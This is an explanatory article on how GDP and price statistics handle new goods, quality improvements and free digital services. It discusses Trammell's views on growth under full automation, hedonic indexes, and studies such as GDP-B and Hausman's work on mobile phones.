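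His theory assumes that a constant number of new goods arrives each year, that each good's quality-adjusted price falls relative to newer goods as it ages, and that very old goods take only a limited share of spending. Measured real GDP then grows at a constant percentage rate, even though neither the number of goods nor any good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

In a toy example, a new product takes 5% of spending for 15 years while its output grows by 40% a year and the output of everything else stays the same. GDP grows by 0.05 × 40%, or 2% a year. When the product matures, its output levels off, and better production methods free workers to make the next one. After 150 years and ten such products, real GDP is about 19 times higher. If the economy began with 100 products, it now has 110.

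Someone counting the products might conclude that GDP has greatly exaggerated the progress, but Horii reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He measures the gain with money-metric utility, the amount of money people would need at the old prices to be as well off as they are now. If no sum would persuade someone to live without modern medicine, the gain since 1830 is infinite. Measured GDP tends to understate this gain in his model because it captures only part of the benefit of new goods. The calculation alone doesn't show which reading is right, since it doesn't specify how much people value the ten new products.

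### Why better measurement wouldn't solve this

Ordinary measurement problems include the unrecorded benefit of a new good when it first appears, home cooking, unpriced things such as good weather, and the use of yearly figures for continuous changes. Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle fix all of these. For example, surveys could ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free app. If everyone had the same homothetic preferences, perfect fixes would make GDP a perfect measure of prosperity. Otherwise, he says, the fixes improve the measurement of "a quantity that does not exist".

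An earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025), separates the two problems with an example that has full automation and no unrecorded benefit. As in the bread and music example, satisfaction is log(good 1) + good 2. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. When people have one unit of it, a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. Good 2 is initially just expensive enough that nobody buys any, so its arrival brings no immediate benefit for statisticians to miss.

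Productive capacity then grows by 30% a year for 14 years, and all the extra capacity goes into good 2. People end up with one unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2. After that, the output of good 1 doubles every year, while good 2 stops improving. Good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year. Without good 2, GDP would grow by 100% a year. But GDP grew 67-fold in the 14 years before the slowdown, so a forecaster watching it would have noticed the breakthrough.

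Some economists would instead try to fix the price index. Nordhaus has proposed valuing products with new features by how much income people would need without the product to be as well off as they are with it. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, objects that such an income may not exist. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich financier who died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of income could buy antibiotics.

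### Machines that can build themselves

The argument for explosive growth is much simpler. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots. If a robot working full time can build A robots a year, and robots spend a fraction s of their time on this, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A a year. If A is 1 and s is a fifth, that is 20%. With homothetic preferences and no shortage of materials, real GDP grows at the same rate. If technology also improves, A rises and growth accelerates.

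Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he thinks robots could multiply even faster because they could divide the work across specialised factories. Octopuses soon run out of food, and robots would also run out of resources, but even a small fraction of that rate would far exceed any economic growth in history.

A second argument is that if machines did everything people do, but 100 times faster, a thousand years of inventions and economic change could happen in ten. This doesn't require growth to come from copying, but it assumes that growth would have continued for a thousand years anyway, and that research can speed up along with everything else. In a 2025 interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell compared research to engineers improving an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but there is a limit to what any number of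 them can achieve in five minutes.

Formal models also produce very fast growth before automation is complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the GATE simulation gives world growth of 12% a year when machines can do 40% of tasks. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation with three added complications, one of which prevents workers from moving to the remaining tasks. Trammell objects that growth models overwhelmingly assume common, homothetic preferences. Adding delays and bottlenecks to such a model doesn't test what happens when people switch to goods that didn't exist before.

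### How Trammell weighs the two arguments

Trammell finds the robot argument powerful. If machines automate everything, his central guess is that the growth rate eventually reaches a million to ten million times today's. He gives a 50% chance that it reaches between ten and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it reaches ten times or less.

He also sees a one in three chance that a good in fixed supply permanently holds GDP growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and contact with other people. Combining this with the quarter from the other two-thirds gives

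⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

So he gives even odds that peak growth stays within about ten times today's rate. Peak growth here means a rate that lasts long enough for the economy to grow at least tenfold. Ten times today's rate would be roughly 20 to 30% a year, enough to double output every three or four years. The slower half of his forecast therefore includes growth that no large economy has ever sustained.

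Two-thirds of the probability in that slower half comes from goods in fixed supply, and the other third from the case in which machines make everything. New goods are one of several reasons for slow growth in that case, along with regulation and slow adoption. In 2025, Trammell wrote that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and that new goods could also add to that boost. His numbers are personal judgements, as the models show that slow GDP growth is possible but not how likely it is.

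### What spending patterns can tell us

Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell's 2025 post, argued that the example is really Baumol's cost disease. If good 2 had always been possible to make, people would have started buying it once they had enough of good 1, and growth would have slowed with or without automation. Trammell agreed that the two effects are nearly the same, but Riedel saw no reason for people to shift to slow-growing goods just when AI arrives. Trammell replied that the same advances would both automate old production and make new goods possible, so the coincidence would be unsurprising.

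Riedel also doubted that people's wants have a ceiling. If even a fraction of people have unlimited wants, such as for giant computers or the exploration of other galaxies, their spending could keep GDP growing rapidly. Trammell guesses that satisfaction from today's goods has a ceiling and that new goods repeatedly raise it.

Historical spending gives some support to the idea that people get their fill of particular goods. Trammell cites 2018 research by James Bessen, which found that the share of GDP spent on several important kinds of goods rose as they became more abundant, then fell as demand approached saturation. The decline in computing's share of income since the dot-com boom fits this pattern. Baqaee and Farhi found that the shift towards sectors with slower productivity growth lowered American productivity growth overall. This is closer to the quartet example, but it concerns sectors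 that already existed.

The quartet example also depends on people moving their spending towards goods that improve more slowly, but some evidence points the other way. According to *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017), annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for American households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Growth and rising inequality increased demand for the products that richer households buy, so firms introduced more of them, and the extra competition lowered the prices of existing ones. If AI made everyone richer and the same thing happened, spending would move towards goods that were improving faster, and GDP growth would rise. However, the study covers retail products, while much of the spending in Baumol's argument goes to services such as teaching and nursing.

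## How do price statistics treat new and improved products?

Trammell's examples assume that statisticians record every price correctly and allow for every improvement. In practice, they have to judge how much of a price difference reflects a better product, and new products have no earlier price to compare. If they overstate inflation, they understate real output growth by about the same amount.

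### Matching the same item

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects most of the American prices that BEA uses. Its basic method is to compare the price of an item this month with the price of exactly the same item last month, which economists call a matched-model index. Suppose a price collector follows three laptops in a shop:

| Laptop | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $490 |
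| B | $800 | $784 |
| C | $1,200 | no longer on sale |
| D, which replaces C | – | $1,300 |

Laptops A and B each became 2% cheaper. Laptop D has a faster processor and more memory than C, so a direct comparison of their prices would be unfair. The index is an average of the price changes (here the geometric mean, with equal weights), and it depends on what statisticians do about D:

| Treatment of the replacement | Price change for the third laptop | Change in the index |
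|---|---|---|
| Treat D as the same laptop as C | +8.3% | +1.3% |
| Leave out C and D this month | none used | −2.0% |
| Judge D's extra features to be worth $200 | −7.1% | −3.7% |

If spending on laptops rose by 5%, real output would grow by 3.6% under the first treatment and by 9.1% under the last, even though the prices were recorded correctly in both cases.

Leaving out C and D is a form of imputation, because statisticians in effect assume that the third laptop's quality-adjusted price moved in line with the prices of the other two. From March onwards, they compare D's price with its own earlier price.

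If C and D are on sale side by side, statisticians can instead link them. They treat the $100 difference in price as the value of the difference in quality, so the switch to D has no effect on the index. This works if buyers are indifferent between the two at those prices. If D is a much better deal, the index doesn't reflect what buyers gain by switching.

Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of Windows 95 in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* (2003). BLS matched it to the older combination of MS-DOS and Windows 3.1 without adjusting for quality. Most buyers of Windows 95 could have bought the older software instead, often for less, so they evidently thought the improvements were worth more than the extra cost.

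### Products that vanish

Imputation causes a systematic error when products disappear because much better ones have replaced them. The prices of the surviving products are then a poor guide to the price of what the new products offer. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors estimated the size of this error in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019).

They couldn't observe the quality of every new product, so they looked at market shares. If newcomers were no better value than the products they replaced, the surviving products should keep their combined share of sales. A falling share means that buyers prefer the newcomers, and the elasticity of substitution shows how much better the newcomers must be to have attracted them:

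missing growth ≈ percentage fall in the survivors' share ÷ (s − 1)

Suppose products on sale in both years made up 98% of sales in the first year and 96.5% in the second, a fall of about 1.5%. With an elasticity s of 4, missing growth is about 0.5 percentage points. With an elasticity of 3, it is nearly 0.8 points, because when buyers switch less easily, the same shift in sales implies a bigger improvement.

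Using US census data on nonfarm businesses, Aghion and his co-authors estimate the missing growth at about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013. Most of it came from hotels and restaurants and little from manufacturing, although people usually associate this error with electronics. They use the opening and closing of business premises as a proxy for the arrival and disappearance of products. But a new restaurant may win customers because it opened in a growing suburb, even if its food is no better than its competitors'. In that case, some of the missing growth is a gain from convenience, and some may be no gain at all.

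### Products with no predecessor

A completely new product has no earlier model to match. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed a way to supply the missing price. People buy none of a good before it exists, just as they would buy none if its price were prohibitive. Statisticians can therefore treat the good as if it had always existed at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert, 2017) explains that they can then use the ordinary index formulas.

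Take an invented phone. At a price of P dollars, people buy 100,000 − 100P phones a year, so nobody buys one at $1,000. The maker launches it at $800, and the price then falls:

| | Price | Phones bought a year | Spending | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch (reservation price) | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Launch | $800 | 20,000 | $16 million | $2 million |
| Phone enters the price index | $400 | 60,000 | $24 million | $18 million |
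| Some years later | $300 | 70,000 | $21 million | $24.5 million |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. At launch, the most eager buyer would have paid almost $1,000 and the least eager exactly $800. The average buyer therefore gains $100, for a total of $2 million across 20,000 buyers.

Once the phone is in the index, statisticians record the fall from $400 to $300, which is worth $6.5 million a year to buyers. They never record the other $18 million, of which $2 million is the gain at launch and $16 million comes from price cuts before the phone entered the index. In this example, adding the phone on the day of its launch would capture most of the missing gain without requiring an estimate of its reservation price.

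Spending on the phone enters GDP from the beginning, but until the phone enters the price index, statisticians have to divide that spending by another index, such as one for landline calls. Suppose that between the phone's launch and its entry into the price index, spending on it rises by 50% and the number of phones triples. If landline prices are flat, real output appears to have grown by 50% when it grew by 200%.

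Suppose that when phones launch, people who used to spend $100 million on other things now spend $84 million on those and $16 million on phones. Without a reservation price, the calculation shows no growth. With one, the phones are worth $20 million at the old prices, so the new basket is worth $104 million, or 4% more than the old one. At the new prices, both baskets are worth $100 million. The Fisher index therefore shows growth of 2.0%, or about $2 million, which is the consumer surplus from the phones.

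### How far to trust a reservation price

Nobody observes demand near the reservation price, since the good was never on sale there. Hausman suggests a cautious shortcut that draws a straight line through the current price and quantity, with the slope that demand has at that point:

consumer surplus = ½ × spending ÷ price elasticity

The price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For the phone at launch it is 4, so the formula gives ½ × 16 ÷ 4, or $2 million. Real demand curves usually get steeper at high prices, because a few people would pay a lot for a new product, so he regards the straight-line estimate as a lower bound.

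The bound from a straight-line demand curve can be far below estimates from other curves. If the elasticity is 2 at every price, consumer surplus equals total spending on the good. With a straight-line curve that has the same elasticity at today's price, it is a quarter of that. It is hard to tell from sales data after launch which curve is right at prices that nobody charged.

Hausman also reports a dispute about whether most new goods matter. The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued that many are trivial variations that do little for consumers. Hausman, who had estimated substantial gains even from the breakfast cereal Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, replied that launching a product nationally can cost tens of millions of dollars, and firms only do it if they expect to earn that back. With a straight demand curve, consumer surplus is half of the firm's profit before launch costs, so buyers should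 gain at least half of what the launch cost. But Hausman notes that some of that profit may come from taking customers from rival firms, so the gain to the economy can be smaller than the gain to buyers of the new product.

A National Research Council panel reviewed the American consumer price index (CPI) in 2002 and recommended that BLS continue to make no adjustment for the gains from new goods. Hausman thought the panel was too willing to accept existing practice and pointed out that BLS had paid for most of the study.

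### Mobile phones

Mobile phone service went on sale in the United States in 1983, but BLS did not add it to the CPI until 1998. By the end of 1996, Americans were using about 42 million mobile phones. They were spending about $24 billion a year on the service, roughly a third as much as on long-distance calls, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*.

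The official price index for telecommunications rose 8.5% between 1988 and 1996, or 1.02% a year. *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, a 1997 working paper by Hausman, found that prices fell 9.7% over the same period, or 1.28% a year, once mobile service was included. By that estimate, the official index overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. The version Hausman published in a journal in 1999 gives a lower range, from 0.8 to 1.9 points, and later accounts quote different figures depending on which version they follow. In all of them, the official index rises while the corrected one falls or rises much more slowly.

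An error of this size in one category has little effect on measured total growth. If telecommunications made up 2% of consumer spending, a bias of 2.3 points would lower measured growth in real consumption by less than 0.05 points a year.

The gain in consumer surplus from mobile phones looks much larger. Hausman put it at over $50 billion a year in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999. The 1994 figure is about twice what people spent on mobile service in 1996, and it depends on the shape of the demand curve at high prices. Hausman (1997) put the gain from voice messaging, which local telephone companies introduced in 1990, at $1.27 billion a year by 1994. Most new services probably produce gains closer to those from voice messaging than to those from the mobile phone, so statisticians could make most of the correction for new goods by adjusting for a few of them.

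### The price of light

Nordhaus also studied light, a good whose quality he could measure over thousands of years. People buy candles, gas and electricity partly for light, and physicists measure light in lumens. He could therefore compare a thousand lumen-hours from a wood fire with the same amount from an electric bulb.

He worked out how much light each device produces from a given amount of fuel, and combined this with the fuel's price to get a price for light itself. He measured the oldest devices himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood, then lit a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil, measuring the light from each with a light meter. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a better light.

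He also expressed the price in hours of work to compare it across centuries. According to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, the work needed to buy a thousand lumen-hours fell from 5.4 hours in 1800 to 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. Part of this 45,000-fold fall reflects higher wages.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, used money prices to estimate that conventional price indexes for light had overstated price growth by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, an average error of 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year.

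A conventional index mismeasures the price of light because it tracks the prices of the things people buy to get light, such as electricity, rather than the price of light itself. An electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883. Ordinary bulbs gave 14 by 1990, and compact fluorescent bulbs gave 68 in 1992. An index that tracked the price of a unit of electricity would miss this 26-fold improvement. Matching also fails whenever people switch from one technology to the next, because the price of a candle isn't directly comparable to the price of a kilowatt-hour.

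The price of lighting fell similarly in the United Kingdom. Fouquet and Pearson, in *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimate that lighting there cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while GDP per person rose 15-fold.

Light is a small part of spending, so the error in its price has had little effect on total growth. If light had taken a constant 1% of spending, a thousandfold error would have reduced recorded growth over two centuries by a total of about 7%. Nordhaus took his result as a sign that statisticians had made similar errors elsewhere and significantly understated the growth of real output and wages. This is a much bigger claim than the one about light and harder to test, because few goods have a single physical measure of quality that means the same thing in 1800 and in 1992.

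Even for light, counting lumens misses some of the benefit. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) point out in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods* that the electric bulb also saved the time people had spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and made the evening useful for reading or work. Lumens can also overstate the benefit, because the average Briton used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, and the later lumens can't have been worth as much as the first.

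### Hedonic adjustment and computers

Most products have many features, and buyers care about them to different degrees. Hedonic adjustment uses prices themselves to find out how much. A statistician collects the prices and features of many models and fits an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × log(performance) + d × (1 if the price is from the later year, otherwise 0)

Here b measures how much more buyers pay for a better model, and d measures how much the price of a model with the same performance changed between the two years. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) fitted this equation to Intel's desktop microprocessors. For 2011 and 2012, b was 2.62 and d was −0.45, so a chip with 10% more performance cost about 28% more, and the price of a given level of performance fell by 36% in a year. Unlike matching, this method works even if no chip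 was on sale in both years.

BEA began using hedonic prices for computers in the mid-1980s. Until then it had assumed that computer prices never changed, so real investment in computers grew only as fast as firms' spending on them.

Researchers in the 1980s already disagreed about which prices to use in the equation. Byrne and colleagues recount that several wanted to use only each mainframe's launch price, because old models often stayed on the list at their original prices after better ones had arrived, and IBM's list prices might have left out discounts.

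The consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, or about 10% a year, as the blog Conversable Economist explains. Shoppers' bills fell far less. If a household spent $1,000 on a computer in both 2005 and 2018, the accounts would count the later purchase as four times as much computer. Without this correction for quality, they would show no progress for that household.

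### Computer chips after 2000

The official American price index for microprocessors, part of the producer price index, fell by 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 but by only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that progress in chips had nearly stopped. Byrne and colleagues showed that Intel had changed how it priced its chips, which made it unreliable to measure price changes by matching the same model over time.

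A matched-model index averages the price changes of chips already on sale, so if Intel leaves those prices alone, the index stays flat however good the next chip is. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip within a year of its launch because a better one had come out, so the index picked up the effect of the new chip. The share of chips with such a cut fell to about 60% for those launched between 2004 and 2009, and to about 20% for later ones.

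Byrne and colleagues measured each chip's performance with scores from SPEC, an organisation that publishes standard tests in which chips carry out tasks like word processing and speech recognition. In their preferred version they used the prices from a chip's first year, in case Intel was giving discounts on older chips that it didn't publish. They obtained the following average changes in price per year:

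| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (matching) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Over the last four years, their preferred index fell by 89% and the official one by 22%. List prices alone make the official figure hard to believe. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end, and the new chips performed better than earlier ones.

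The last row shows that hedonic adjustment can fail too. For chips, it uses technical features such as clock speed (the number of basic steps a chip performs each second), number of cores and amount of memory. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat, so Intel put several processors on each chip and improved their design. An equation that relied heavily on clock speed therefore missed most of users' gains.

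Despite the size of the error, Byrne and colleagues say that their index would change real GDP growth little, because most chips are intermediate goods and net exports of chips are small. A better chip index would mainly shift measured productivity growth from computer makers to chip makers, because computer makers would be counted as using more real input to make the same computers.

### British telecoms

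Britons used nearly 24 times as much data in 2017 as in 2010. Yet the telecoms industry's real value added fell by 8% between 2010 and 2016, and its productivity growth was among the slowest of any industry, according to *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2020). The paper attributes most of this contradiction to the price index used to deflate the industry's revenue.

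In an earlier version of the study, Abdirahman and colleagues estimated that telecoms prices fell by between 35% and 90% from 2010 to 2015, considerably more than in the official index. If revenue was constant, a 35% fall would mean real output grew by about half, and a 90% fall would mean it grew tenfold.

The range is this wide because economists and engineers define the product differently. Suppose a customer pays £90 for calls that use one gigabyte of network capacity, and £10 for one gigabyte of data. The next year, prices are the same, but she makes her calls through an internet app and spends the whole £100 on ten gigabytes of data. An index that follows the price of each service separately shows no change, but the average price she pays per gigabyte has fallen 80%, from £50 to £10.

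The lower price is a better guide if an internet call is as good as a phone call, but a worse one if most of the extra data goes on sharper video that the customer would hardly miss. *Telecoms Deflators* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2020) finds that text, voice and data are becoming closer substitutes, which strengthens the case for a common unit. Statisticians then have to choose between weighting the three by volume, which gives almost all the weight to data, and weighting them by revenue.

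The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the British statistical agency, introduced an improved telecoms deflator into the national accounts in its 2021 annual revision. *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics* (2026), a summary from the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, quotes Richard Heys, who works at the ONS and co-wrote the research behind the deflator, as saying that the work "directly contributed to higher recorded GDP growth". Statistics Netherlands is reviewing the research for an update to its own price statistics planned for 2028, nearly two decades after the growth in mobile data began.

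### Objections to large corrections

The most common complaint about hedonic adjustment is that it measures what a product can do rather than what people get out of it. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be valuable up to some point and much less valuable beyond it. In principle, the hedonic equation accounts for this because it values performance by what people pay for it. Intel's customers, for example, paid 28% more for a chip that was 10% faster because the extra speed was useful to them. But such prices mainly reflect the people who choose between similar models. They don't measure what a typical user gains when all the models become ten times faster at once, especially if new software soon uses up the extra speed.

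Buyers also can't always choose a lower price instead of better quality. Someone who would be happy with a 2005 computer at a quarter of its 2005 price usually can't find one in a shop in 2018. The index then overstates this person's gain, though it may be right for someone who wanted the extra power.

Another objection is that prices can fall for reasons other than technical progress. Aizcorbe's *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* notes that Intel dominated the market for microprocessors, so some of the steep fall in their prices may have come from narrower profit margins. This doesn't cast doubt on the growth in real output, because customers benefit from a price cut whatever its cause, but it means the fall in prices may overstate technical progress.

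Statisticians also have to decide how much to trust a hedonic equation when different versions give very different results. Byrne and colleagues' estimates of the annual price decline between 2009 and 2013 range from 12% to 47%, depending on how they measure quality and which prices they use. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) say that agencies apply the method conservatively and treat even declines of 20 to 30% a year as outliers, whereas their own index for AI services falls by about 94%. A cautious agency will probably understate very rapid progress, but a less cautious one could report enormous growth because it chose a poor benchmark.

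Bresnahan and Gordon describe a thought experiment that casts doubt on any single correction. Someone has $1,000 to spend from the Sears, Roebuck catalogues of 1893 and 1993, each at its own prices. Most people would want to spend the first few hundred dollars on goods such as work trousers from the 1893 catalogue, and the rest on video recorders and compact-disc players from the 1993 one. No single inflation rate between the two years suits both parts of the order, and a poor household would care more about the price of basics like trousers.

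### Lost growth and delayed growth

If a good enters the price index late, statisticians never add back the growth they missed. In the phone example, they correctly record the price falling from $400 to $300 but miss the earlier fall from $800 to $400. Recorded growth is accurate from then on, but recorded output stays too low permanently.

If the agency later corrects its old figures, as the ONS did for telecoms, the missing growth is recorded late rather than lost. The British accounts available in 2016 showed the industry shrinking, but a few years later the revised accounts showed growth over the same years. Revisions like this need someone to notice the problem, agree on a better method and find old data to apply it to. No agency has any reason to do this for light before 1900.

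Adding a product to the index late matters less when the product improves slowly at first. Bresnahan and Gordon stress that cars needed roads and petrol stations, and computers needed software, before people got much out of them. If most of the gain comes after statisticians have added the product, they miss only a small part. They miss the most when a product becomes good, cheap and popular within a few years, before it reaches the index.

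A constant error also doesn't hide a jump in growth. If statisticians always miss half a percentage point of growth and true growth rises from 2% to 4%, recorded growth rises by the same two points, from 1.5% to 3.5%. But faster progress probably means that new products replace old ones more quickly, which makes the error larger. If the error doubled along with true growth, recorded growth would still double, from 1.5% to 3%, but a quarter of the increase would be missing. To hide the jump completely, the error would have to rise by two points, from 0.5 to 2.5.

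## How much growth do free digital services and price errors leave out?

The price errors described so far affect products that people buy. Even a perfect price index would leave free services out of GDP, because there is no spending on them for statisticians to divide by the index.

### Advertising and free services

Suppose a soap maker sells $100 million of soap a year and spends $10 million of that on advertisements in a free search engine. Advertising is an intermediate input, like the silicon in a laptop, so GDP counts it only as part of the price of the soap. The $100 million that households spend on soap therefore includes the search company's wages and profits. But household consumption excludes searches, so GDP would not change if the search engine became ten times more useful and its advertising revenue stayed the same.

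Free services distort GDP less when firms use them. If a salesperson translates an email with a free chatbot and wins an order, GDP includes the order. Statisticians credit the gain to the salesperson's firm rather than to the chatbot's maker, but the total is right. The gains that GDP misses are mostly those people get from using free services at home.

Some free services have no advertising. Statisticians value what non-profit organisations produce at what it costs to produce, so Wikipedia enters GDP at roughly its running costs, however many people read it.

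In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid plan in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users of its chatbot. Well over nine in ten users therefore paid nothing.

### When a phone replaces a camera

Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016 because people had started taking photographs with their phones. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of photographs taken each year rose from 350 billion to about 2.5 trillion over roughly the same period. Developing and printing a photograph used to cost up to 50 cents, while taking one more on a phone costs almost nothing.

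Suppose someone spends $10,000 a year, with $200 going on a camera, $300 on a phone and $9,500 on other things. To keep the sums simple, she replaces both devices every year. The next year, a $300 phone comes with an equally good camera, so she stops buying a separate one.

| | Spending | Real output if statisticians treat the new phone like the old one | Real output if they treat it as a phone plus a camera |
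|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After, if she doesn't spend the $200 | $9,800 | $9,800 | $10,000 |
| After, if she spends it on other things | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,200 |

Recorded output falls by 2% if she leaves the $200 in the bank and is flat if she spends it. In both cases she has everything she had before, plus either the $200 or $200 of extra goods.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a similar example in which GDP falls by exactly as much as consumers gain. That is the first case, and it is less likely for a whole economy because most people spend what they save on cameras, and most people who made cameras find other work. GDP therefore usually misses some growth rather than falling. Coyle and Poquiz think AI could cause an actual fall in the short run. If a chatbot handles questions that a clinic or a law firm used to charge for, those charges disappear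 from GDP at once, and other output may take time to replace them.

Statisticians can fix the camera problem by adjusting the price index for phones, which BLS began to do in January 2018. That doesn't work when a household stops buying encyclopedias and reads Wikipedia instead, because there is no purchase whose price they can adjust.

### Paying people to give up Facebook

In *GDP-B* (the B stands for "benefits"), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Erwin Diewert, Felix Eggers and Kevin Fox propose a companion to GDP that includes what people gain from free goods. They measure the gain by offering people money to give up a service.

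In their main experiment, 2,885 American Facebook users each chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. The researchers picked each payment at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choices of one participant in every 200, and checked remotely that those who had taken the money stayed off the site. A participant who lied about the value of Facebook therefore risked losing it for too little money, or missing a payment worth taking.

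The median user would have accepted $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned this into growth in two ways.

The simpler way adds the value of Facebook to GDP. With 202 million American users in 2017, that value comes to $102 billion, or about half a percent of that year's GDP. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so the whole amount counts as growth. Including it raises total growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.68 percentage points, or 0.05 points a year.

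The other method uses a reservation price, as in the earlier example of the new phone. They estimated that nobody would have used the 2017 version of Facebook at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,800 in 2017 dollars. The gain per user is half of the fall from $2,800 to $506, or nearly $1,150, and the total is $231 billion. This adds an average of 0.11 percentage points a year to growth, or 0.08 after compounding.

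The result depends heavily on the reservation price, which they had to guess from answers near the top of the range:

| How they set the reservation price | Price in 2003 dollars | Annual growth, 2003–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Official GDP, without Facebook | – | 1.83% |
| Twice the median valuation | $780 | 1.84% |
| Straight line through the answers, leaving out the $1 and $1,000 offers | $2,152 | 1.91% |
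| Straight line through all the answers | $8,126 | 2.20% |

The gain from a single website is either negligible or a fifth of all American growth, depending on how two of the twelve offers are treated. More than a fifth of participants refused even $1,000, which suggests the highest figure isn't absurd but also means a minority of users determines the estimate.

Someone may also demand a high price to leave Facebook by themselves but a much lower one if all their friends left too, because much of the point of Facebook is that other people use it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found that they reported slightly greater well-being and used it less afterwards. If people overvalue a service out of habit, the payment they demand to give it up overstates what they gain from it.

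The same project asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest sum they would accept to go without their smartphone cameras for a month. For one in fifty, the researchers drew a random price, and if it was higher than the student's bid, they paid that price and covered the camera with tape that broke if peeled off. The median was about €68 a month, with a wide margin of error (€34 to €137). A Dutch phone maker was selling a pair of replacement cameras for €70, so a month's use was worth about as much as the hardware. *GDP-B* calculates that including this benefit raises Dutch growth by 0.21 percentage points a year, although its abstract gives 0.63. Students at one university also aren't representative of the Netherlands.

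### What free services cost to provide

Two economists at BEA and one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia have tried to include free services in GDP while following the rules of national accounting. Their paper, *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), treats a free service as barter. In the soap example, users receive $10 million of searches in exchange for looking at $10 million of advertisements, so GDP would be $110 million instead of $100 million. Statisticians already do something similar for homeowners, by adding the rent they would otherwise have paid.

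The method covers newspapers, television and company websites as well as digital services. In 2025, businesses provided $538 billion of media funded by advertising and $951 billion of information funded by marketing budgets. Free versions of chatbots count in the second group, as marketing for the paid versions. Nakamura and colleagues subtract the cost of selling advertisements and whatever businesses use themselves, and add the rest to household consumption.

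This raises real GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points a year between 1929 and 1995, 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. An earlier study using the same method, *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, put growth between 2005 and 2015 at 1.53% a year instead of the official 1.42%.

Facebook alone therefore adds about as much in *GDP-B* as all free content does in the barter calculation for 1995 to 2022. The barter method values a service at what it costs to provide, while *GDP-B* values it at what people would lose without it. A search costs the company very little to provide, but someone looking for the nearest hospital would pay a lot for it.

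The cost-based figure is more consistent with the rest of GDP. GDP counts tap water at its price, although people would pay almost anything for it if they had none. Counting Facebook at its full benefit but water only at its price would overstate Facebook's size relative to water. However, the cost-based figure leaves out most of what free services do to make people better off.

The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods* takes a third approach, valuing free services at the price of paid versions. This probably overstates the benefit to people who could have bought the paid version but decided it wasn't worth the money.

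The choice of method matters even more for content that users make themselves. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 76 billion hours in 2016 producing online content, such as posts and comments. At the $1.48 an hour that television viewers in effect earn by watching commercials, that content was worth $113 billion. At the average wage it was worth $1.5 trillion, and at a programmer's pay $2.5 trillion. They prefer a rate of about $2 an hour, and they leave this content out of their GDP figures because it is unpaid household work.

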